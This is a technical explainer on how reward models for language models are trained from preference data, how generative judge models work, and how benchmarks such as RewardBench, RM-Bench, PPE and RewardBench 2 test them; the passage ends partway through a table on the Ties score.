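In Magpie, a Llama model writes both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. The Skywork team kept the 30% of mathematics and coding pairs with the highest average scores, and 10% of the rest. In WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. An early version of the reward model handled the straightforward cases, so the team concentrated on prompts written to mislead.

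Nearly three quarters of the labels in this mixture therefore come from another reward model, ArmoRM. The team found that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8B Llama model above those from 70B models. To restore the order it expected, the team subtracted 0.1 from the scores for the 8B model's answers and 0.05 from the scores for the older 70B model's answers. This fixed one bias, but ArmoRM may have others that are harder to see.

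Combining more datasets does not necessarily produce a better reward model. The Skywork team later trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets, and one on all of them together. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives agreement with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers.

| Training data | Labelled by | Average over seven benchmarks | Agreement with Arena users |
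|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mix | Mostly language models | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| All 39 datasets | Mixed | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B mix | Mostly language models | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | Website users | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| OffsetBias | GPT-4 | 57.9 | 51.3 |

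A model trained on HelpSteer3 scores within a point of models trained on datasets several times larger, which suggests that careful labelling can make up for much of the difference in quantity. The model trained on Arena votes is the best at predicting Arena votes but one of the weaker models overall. Arena users vote quickly and without guidelines, so their votes reflect what people like at first sight more than which answer is correct.

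### Constructed pairs

In ordinary preference data, fluent and well-formatted answers are usually the better ones, so a reward model can fit the data largely by rewarding fluency and formatting. Some developers therefore construct pairs in which the more polished answer is wrong. In OffsetBias, an early collection of such pairs, the rejected answers come from strong models and read well but contain specific errors.

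Wang, Lee and colleagues adapted the idea for Nemotron-Cascade. Their 82,000 pairs include about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, which leaves roughly 36,000 that they constructed. To make these, DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a prompt so that it is slightly off-topic. A question about storing fresh basil, for example, might become one about dried basil. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answers the rewritten prompt, and the weaker DeepSeek-V3 answers the original. The training pair uses the original prompt, with the weaker model's answer as chosen and the stronger model's answer as rejected. The rejected answer may be better written, but it doesn't answer the original question, so the reward model has to compare each answer with the prompt to rank the pair correctly.

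The team also tried simply telling strong models to write subtly wrong answers, but this did not work.

The opposite arrangement shows why it matters which model writes the rejected answer. Melikidze and colleagues tested pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a 32B Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6B version, with no judge. Policies trained directly on these pairs with DPO did very well, but a reward model trained on them scored only 39% on RewardBench 2. A reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a language model scored 57%. The researchers attribute the low score to a lack of variety in the pairs. The reward model may also have learned to recognise the larger model's writing, which would help little in comparing other models' answers.

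Constructed pairs work best as a supplement to other preference data. OffsetBias is part of the successful Skywork mixture, but a model trained on it alone was one of the weakest in the comparison above.

### Cleaning 40 million pairs

The Skywork team gathered about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources into a collection called SynPref-40M. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The team filtered the pairs for quality and trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 models on the 26 million that remained.

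The first stage combines people and language models:

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants and how an annotator should judge the answers.
2. Annotators check a small set of pairs, starting from the Skywork 80K. They can search the web, consult language models and have code run, but they must make the final decision themselves. The results are known as gold pairs.
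3. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, called silver pairs, and tests it on the gold pairs. It then searches the unchecked data for pairs similar to those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label the pairs that this search finds. Before judging a pair, they see up to eight similar ones with human labels. Each model judges the pair more than once, and the team combines the verdicts within and then across models.

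The new silver pairs go into the next round of training. The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the human's choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the search returns eight similar pairs. Otherwise it returns 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. Labelling therefore goes mainly to pairs similar to those where p was low.

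After eight rounds, this stage had produced about 1 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, worked on it for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a second one trained only on human-checked pairs. If the first reward model ranks a pair differently from its existing label, language models judge the pair as in step 4. A pair stays in the dataset if its label agrees with the second reward model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

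To check this filter, people judged a random sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept, compared with 71% when the team used two of its older reward models as the filter. Many of the discarded pairs were labelled the wrong way round. When the team reversed the labels that its filter had identified as wrong, people agreed with the reversed labels 92% of the time.

### What the human labels added

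The team tested an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage gave a reward model no better than the one trained on the initial seed data. With curation, scores kept rising, and rose most in the second stage. The next table shows the average benchmark score through the first stage.

| Data added in each round | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
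|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Most of the benefit depends on the human labels. In the first round, curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

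The annotators' labels were also more useful when they had help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions from step 1, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. In a separate experiment, human curation improved the model by 2.3 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. People without tools are apparently not very good at checking facts, mathematics or code, and much of this dataset consists of such questions.

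An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, only 1.8% of the 16 million, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team had removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with benchmark prompts.

The team also compared labelling methods by how often each reproduced the gold labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of the labels, people without language models 81%, and language models guided by human examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison favours the last method because the annotators who made the gold labels had also used language models.

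The cleaning also changes what kind of preferences the data contain. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The team estimates that about three quarters of the dataset is objective and about the same share is uncontroversial. It acknowledges that its protocol may miss minority preferences. However, it had reason to avoid conflicting labels, because reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments tended to learn superficial features such as text format.

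### What improves with more data

Internet forums are a large source of human preferences that doesn't require paid annotators. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments. The dataset treats a comment as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher score, because older comments have had more time to collect votes.

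In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net upvotes counts as the better one. They chose StackExchange after training reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The models scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Data from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3, which suggests that much of what voters there reward also applies to other subjects.

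The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured how their loss changed with more data. The results depended on the type of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain deliberately flawed answers. Loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- **Objective tests** have a correct answer, as in mathematics and coding. The 72B model improved on all six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5B model did not improve on any.
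- **Subjective tests** use the opinions of Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, even for the largest model.

Style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. With more data, accuracy on the second kind of pair rose while accuracy on the first held steady, so the model was relying less on length. But Arena users and GPT-4 are sensitive to length and formatting, so a reward model that relies less on these will agree with them less often. Adjusting for style changed the results considerably for Arena users and GPT-4 but hardly at all for HelpSteer2's trained annotators. More data still failed to help after the adjustment, so style is not the full explanation.

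The finding may reflect StackExchange votes more than subjective preferences in general. Gains from Skywork's uncurated data stalled in a similar way, but the curated data raised its 8B model's agreement with Arena users from 62.2% to 77.3%. Perhaps more data helps with subjective questions only if the people who label it want roughly the same things as the people in the test.

Forum votes are also useful as a first stage of training. When the researchers fine-tuned on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 pairs, starting from the 72B WorldPM model instead of ordinary Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on one set of mathematics comparisons from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%. This fits NVIDIA's result with its own 82,000 pairs, where WorldPM's early lead had disappeared by the end of training.

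### Newer datasets and licences

Reward models built in 2026 still use much of the older data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports training on 130,000 examples, mainly from Skywork 80K and UltraFeedback. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (September 2026) takes its training pairs from UltraFeedback and the first two HelpSteer datasets. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses in 2023, so its judgements still influence new reward models.

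ActiveUltraFeedback, released in March 2026, keeps the prompts of the original UltraFeedback but changes how pairs are chosen. Thirty open-weight models answer each prompt. A reward model estimates how good each answer is and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system uses these estimates to pick two answers for a language model to judge. The best method picks pairs in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other. Melikidze and colleagues found that it raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 from 58.5% with the original UltraFeedback pairs to about 63%. When they applied their methods to the prompts of Skywork 80K, however, the original Skywork pairs still produced better reward models.

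Licences limit who can use these datasets. HelpSteer3 has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution, and the licences of HH-RLHF and Open Assistant are similarly permissive. OpenAI's terms of use can restrict datasets with GPT-4 labels in some commercial settings. These datasets include UltraFeedback and the Skywork 80K, which contains GPT-4 labels through OffsetBias. To avoid this problem in HelpSteer3, NVIDIA generated answers only with models whose terms permit commercial use, and replaced any ChatGPT replies already in the conversations with replies from those models.

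## How do reward models that write out their judgement work?

A generative reward model keeps the text-producing output layer that developers remove to make a scalar reward model. It reads a prompt with one or more answers, usually writes some reasoning, and ends with a verdict, such as "A is better", or a score for each answer. A short program then extracts the verdict or scores and turns them into a training signal for the policy. Researchers often call such a model a judge.

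The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to compare two answers. Small models do this badly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, picks the better answer in only 69.5% of RewardBench comparisons. Most of the recent open judges therefore get further training.

### Using preference labels as an answer key

Preference data usually contain no written-out judgements for a reward model to imitate, but reinforcement learning can train the model without them. The model writes several judgements of the same pair of responses, a program checks each verdict against the preference label, and GRPO makes the judgements with correct verdicts more likely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training improves the reasoning only where that leads to better verdicts.

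In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta to train Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their 22,000 training pairs needed no human labels. For chat prompts, the rejected answer responded to an altered version of the prompt, as in NVIDIA's constructed pairs, and for mathematics problems it had the wrong result. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The 8B judge's RewardBench score rose from 69.5 to 85.7. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, work out an answer of their own and check the two given answers against it.

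*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) built similar steps into the judge's instructions. The judge first decides whether the task is chat or reasoning, such as mathematics or code. For reasoning, it solves the problem before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a rubric, a list of criteria with percentage weights, and explains why they suit the question. The team first trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,700 example judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of Claude's attempts reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the correct one. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs.

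Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from the reinforcement learning, which raised the 32B model's score from 85.8 with instructions alone to 89.5. Rubrics, sorting tasks into two types, and the example judgements each added less than a point, bringing the final score to 91.4.

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts also rewards shortcuts that produce them. Chen and colleagues found that in one part of the Skywork 80K dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a speaker's turn, while the chosen answers did not. A judge could have learned to check for the marker instead of evaluating the answers. They left out this part, which made up about 30% of the dataset.

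*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) also found that reinforcement learning worked much better than imitation. Raychev and colleagues trained 4B judges to compare short stories, using a larger judge's verdicts as the labels. Accuracy was 60.0% without training, 64.7% after imitating a 32B model's reasoning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. However, policies trained with the reasoning judges were usually worse than policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict.

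### Self-written principles and weighted votes

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge based on Gemma 2, writes the principles for each judgement before applying them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether principles help. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, Gemma without further training chose correctly 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it had written itself. It reached 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct choice. That last figure is inflated because the team used the test's own answers to select the principles, but it suggested that a model could gain from learning to write better ones.

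Training had two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model wrote three judgements of each example. The team kept the correct ones and discarded examples that were too easy. It also produced some judgements by telling the model the best answer in advance, but these sometimes skipped the reasoning, especially on mathematics and similar tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. When the judge compared several answers, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

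The trained judge can read any number of answers together. It writes its principles, criticises each answer and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average score across four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

The judge can produce different principles and scores each time it runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues use this variation to improve its accuracy by sampling up to 32 judgements, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and adding up each answer's scores. Totals from 32 judgements range from 32 to 320, so they can separate answers that would tie on a ten-point scale. Repeated sampling can't help a scalar reward model, which normally returns the same number every time.

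Some judgements are poor, so a second model, called a meta reward model, filters them. It is a scalar reward model trained to predict whether a judgement is correct, and only the half it rates highest count towards the vote. With 32 judgements, the benchmark average rose to 71.0 with plain voting and 72.8 with the filter.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group, so a judge that compares two answers at a time needs a rule for combining its results. NVIDIA's judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B trained on HelpSteer3, some Chatbot Arena votes and synthetic safety data. After reasoning about two answers, it writes a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each and a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

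The judge's own training reward depends on how far these three numbers are from the labels:

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in first score − error in second score − error in ranking

Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 for helpfulness and 2 for the ranking, and the judge writes 4, 3 and 3. The errors are 0, 1 and 1, so the reward is −2. This formula penalises a small error less than a large one, whereas J1 and RM-R1 treat all wrong verdicts alike.

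During Nemotron 3 Nano's training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer took part in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

If the judge gives two answers the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first answer's score rises by 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second's falls by the same amount. If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. Oddly, this gap of 3 is wider than the gap of 2 between answers that the judge scores 5 and 3.

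### Nemotron-Cascade 2

For Nemotron-Cascade 2, released in March 2026, NVIDIA compared all 120 pairs of responses for each prompt. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the quality of the training signal as their reason. They again used a Qwen3-235B judge, trained in the HelpSteer3 style, to guide a policy with 30 billion parameters. This stage lasted about 30 steps, each with 128 prompts, so the judge had to make at least 15,360 comparisons per step.

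Both projects also reward brevity. The judge reads only the final answer, but in NVIDIA's earlier experiments the policy reasoned at increasing length before answering, which most chat prompts do not require. The first adjustment compares the lengths of the reasoning within a group of answers. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. NVIDIA then subtracts the group's average weight from each weight and multiplies the result by 0.5. The next table shows an example with four answers.

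| Tokens of reasoning | Weight | Change to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

The same calculation applies to the length of the final answer. It compares only answers to the same prompt, so a difficult question that needs long answers does not lower the rewards of the whole group.

The second adjustment adds 0.5 for the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 for the shortest final answer, but only if the judge's score for that answer is in the top fifth of the group. Together, the adjustments can shift the difference between two answers by up to 2 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the adjustments made the policy 30% less wordy without reducing its accuracy.

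RLHF made the first Nemotron-Cascade models worse at following strict instructions. Wang, Lee and colleagues suggested that a stronger reward model, such as a large generative one, might solve the problem. Yang and colleagues report that RLHF with their judge had a negligible effect on instruction-following. The judge may not fully explain this result, because they also trained for about 30 steps instead of 800, added a KL penalty and trained only in thinking mode. When they included non-thinking mode, instruction-following got much worse.

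### Order bias

Judges that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding.

| Judge | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
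| J1 8B, trained on both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, with consistency reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1 70B, trained on both orders | 72.9% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1 8B, scoring answers separately | n/a | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B, scoring answers separately | n/a | 65.0% | 13.7% |

A judge that guessed at random each time would be correct in both orders 25% of the time, so the untrained Llama model is only slightly better than chance. Training on both orders helps a little, and the consistency reward, which the judge earns only if it is correct in both orders, helps more.

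A consistency reward can easily have no effect. Raychev and colleagues gave correct verdicts an extra point if most of the judge's verdicts were correct in each order of the responses. When the bonus applied, it doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancelled the doubling, so their judges improved for other reasons.

Scoring each answer separately removes order bias, because the judge never sees the other answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judges in the last two rows this way, using only preference pairs. They rewarded a judge when it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. But two answers can receive the same score. The 8B version also separated good and bad answers less clearly than a judge that scored them side by side.

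Developers who use pairwise judges to train a policy often run each comparison in both orders. Raychev and colleagues added the two verdicts and discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. This prevents many inconsistent verdicts from reaching the policy but requires twice as many judgements.

### Credit for appearances

A judge can also prefer a well-presented answer to a better one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two judges compared the same pair of answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first answer was a tidy list of 11 symptoms, some of them not typical. The second explained seven symptoms that were more representative. A 14B judge trained without example judgements chose the first answer, using a rubric that covered relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity but not accuracy. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the largest weight, flagged the doubtful symptoms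 and chose the second.

A judge that looks for signs of care may also reward an answer that promises a careful analysis or states its conclusion with great certainty but offers little substance. Written reasoning makes such mistakes easier to spot, as in the sickle-cell example. But training checks only the verdict, so a sensible explanation does not prove that the judge reached it for the reasons given.

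### Accuracy compared with scalar models

Judges do best on difficult comparisons that require reasoning, while small scalar models remain competitive on other comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors despite differences in style, and RMB covers a wide range of helpfulness and safety scenarios. The following results come from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
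|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1 7B | Generative | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1 14B | Generative | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The 8B scalar model outscores even the 32B judge on RewardBench. Compared with a judge of about its own size, it is well ahead on two of the three benchmarks and level on the third. The larger judges outscore it on RM-Bench, particularly in mathematics, where the 32B judge scores 80.2 and the scalar model 60.6.

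Some of this lead comes from the judge's size and training data. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B model on the same pairs to give only a verdict. This version scored 90.9 on RewardBench, 75.4 on RM-Bench and 65.9 on RMB. Reasoning therefore made almost no difference on RewardBench but added about 4 points on RM-Bench and 7 on RMB.

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a scalar model and a judge from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data as far as possible.

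| Model | RewardBench | RMB | Agreement with Arena users | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered judgements | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

The judge did better on the two broad benchmarks, but the scalar model was better at predicting people's votes and identifying correct answers, even when the judge produced 32 judgements. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect their judge can't reason well enough to check difficult answers thoroughly. J1's results fit this explanation. Its 70B judge scored 72.9 on PPE Correctness, while its 8B judge scored 59.2, below the 61.2 of ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size.

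Better human data can also make up for a lack of written reasoning. A 70B scalar model that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, almost the same as J1 70B's 82.7. They report that generative models trained on the same data did better than the scalar model.

### Cost per judgement

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass. A judge writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. The J1 judges wrote about 500 tokens when comparing two answers and 300 to 400 when scoring one. At 500 tokens per comparison, judging 16 answers takes about 8,000 tokens with the 16 comparisons in NVIDIA's circle, or 60,000 with all 120 pairs. A scalar model needs 16 passes to score the same answers.

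Shorter reasoning would use less compute but be less accurate. When Chen and colleagues varied a 14B judge's token limit from 512 to 8,192, its average score rose with the limit.

Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judges are inefficient, which hinders their use in large-scale online training, but point out that a developer can sample eight judgements in parallel with little extra delay. Chen and colleagues suggest judging one batch of answers while the policy writes the next. If the two tasks take about the same time, judging adds little to the length of training. Both approaches save time, but the developer still has to pay for the computation.

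## How are reward models tested?

Researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts and answers. Usually, each item is a preference pair whose better answer is already known. The reward model scores both answers and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, by any margin. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Some newer benchmarks give each prompt one right answer and several wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right answer above all the others. With four answers, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The format is also harder for good models. If a reward model gets 90% of two-answer comparisons right and its mistakes are independent, it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on the same difficult prompts, so the true figure is higher.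 Still, when scores are lower on a four-answer benchmark than on a two-answer one, part of the drop comes from the format.

### RewardBench

Developers used to test reward models on held-out parts of their preference data. In *RewardBench* (2024), Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) point out that accuracy on the common test sets could not rise above 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. A score of 65% could therefore be close to the best possible.

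RewardBench instead uses pairs with a clear winner, taken from 23 existing sources.

| Category | Pairs | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a weak model's answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A relevant answer and a polished answer to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code and code with a bug |

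The safety category also includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, for which the better answer is the helpful one. The final score weights each category equally, so one Chat pair counts about four times as much as one Reasoning pair.

Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement ranked Starling-RM-34B first when the benchmark launched in March 2024. That model scored 80.8 in later tests by the Skywork team. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that INF Tech released in 2024, scored 95.1.

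Some of the pairs allow shortcuts. In the easiest chat set, the chosen answers average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, so a reward model can do well by preferring longer answers. In the mathematics set, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by style without following the mathematics.

### RM-Bench: substance against style

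RM-Bench, which another group published later in 2024, tests for such shortcuts directly. Its wrong answers differ only slightly from the right ones, sometimes by a single word that introduces a factual error. The benchmark also varies the style of both answers. In easy comparisons the right answer has the more polished style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong answer is more polished. According to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in programming and 129 in chat.

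The following results come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who tested their Skywork-Reward-V2 models alongside older ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B (2024) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The Gemma model scored 94.3 on RewardBench but did worse than random guessing on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, meaning it usually preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one.

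### RMB: choosing from a list

RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world task, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. Besides pairs of answers, it has best-of-N items, in which the reward model has to find the best answer in a list. These items are closer to how developers use reward models, since best-of-N sampling and GRPO both involve several answers to one prompt.

Lists are harder than pairs. The 2024 Skywork Gemma model scored 69.4 overall on RMB but 61.5 on its lists, below GPT-4o's 66.1. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 68.8 on the lists, and the Llama 8B version scored 82.5.

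GPT-4 labeled the data in RMB by rating each answer against criteria written for that prompt, and people then checked the data. A high score on RMB therefore partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

### PPE: human votes and checkable answers

*Preference proxy evaluations*, which introduces the PPE benchmark, argues that language-model labels like these introduce bias even when people verify them. It makes the same objection to altering a good answer to produce a bad one, as RM-Bench does. In the view of LMArena, the team behind PPE and Chatbot Arena, neither method produces pairs that resemble the answers a reward model has to score during RLHF.

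PPE avoids both methods by having two parts. PPE Preference contains about 16,000 pairs of answers with the votes of Chatbot Arena users. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Each prompt has 32 answers from language models, all of which a program can check.

With 32 answers, researchers can vary N. A good reward model should find better answers as the list grows, but a longer list also contains more wrong answers that might fool it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that all their V2 models kept improving with longer lists on all five tests, except the 1.7B model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

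PPE was much harder than RewardBench for the reward models of 2024. INF-ORM scored 64.2 on the human votes and 64.4 on correctness. Both parts have weaknesses. Malik and colleagues avoided human votes in their own benchmark because they are subjective. They note that the correctness prompts come from public tests that developers use to evaluate language models, so those prompts may already have influenced a model's development.

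### JudgeBench: difficult questions

JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was designed for generative judges but also works for scalar reward models. GPT-4o, without long reasoning, averages 59.8, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averages 86.2 at its highest effort setting. Skywork's Llama 8B model averages 80.0, beating o3-mini on knowledge (76.6 against 67.5) but trailing it on coding (78.6 against 100).

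The averaging method can change which model ranks first. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, noticed that the Skywork team had given the four areas equal weight, whereas the official method gives every pair equal weight. o3-mini leads an experimental version of the Skywork 8B model by 86.2 to 83.4 under the team's method, but trails it by 80.9 to about 82 under the official one.

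Other benchmarks each focus on one concern. M-RewardBench covers many languages, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) is for long research reports.

### RewardBench 2

Most of these benchmarks reuse public prompts. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that neither reward models nor policies had seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations with users' consent. The team started with about 3,000 prompts, removed unsuitable ones, and checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. Twenty models supplied most of the answers.

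The benchmark has six domains. Except in Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people |
| Maths | 183 | An incorrect result | Majority vote among models, then people |
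| Safety | 450 | It helps when it should decline | A language model with written standards, then people |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several valid answers | People |

Some of the factual errors occurred naturally, while others came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Reward models did worse on the natural errors than on the deliberate ones. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This check can't catch an error that both models miss, and people only spot-checked the results.

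In the test of precise instructions, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a poor answer might follow the rule while an excellent one broke it, and it would be unclear which was better. The team also removed the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answers worse.

In maths, the most common result among several models' attempts served as the provisional correct answer. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute scalene. One wrong answer is that it is obtuse because 80° is greater than 90°.

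The safety prompts are adapted from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. Recent models nearly always declined correctly, so the team had to get wrong answers from models with weak safeguards or by using jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to bypass safeguards. The team also left out several categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Since every item pairs one answer that declines with three that comply, a reward model that always favoured refusals would probably do well. The original RewardBench is better at catching this fault because it includes 250 harmless prompts.

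Focus uses the same idea as NVIDIA's constructed training pairs. One prompt asks for arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers instead discuss the bombings' effects on the environment, international relations and public opinion.

### The Ties score

Ties tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score each of them above "brown" without scoring red much higher than green.

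The score combines two tests. In the first, the reward model must rate every right answer above every wrong one. In the second, the gap between the lowest-rated right answer and the highest-rated wrong one must be larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated right answers. The following table applies both tests to three hypothetical reward models, using only three of the right answers.

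| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Violet | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
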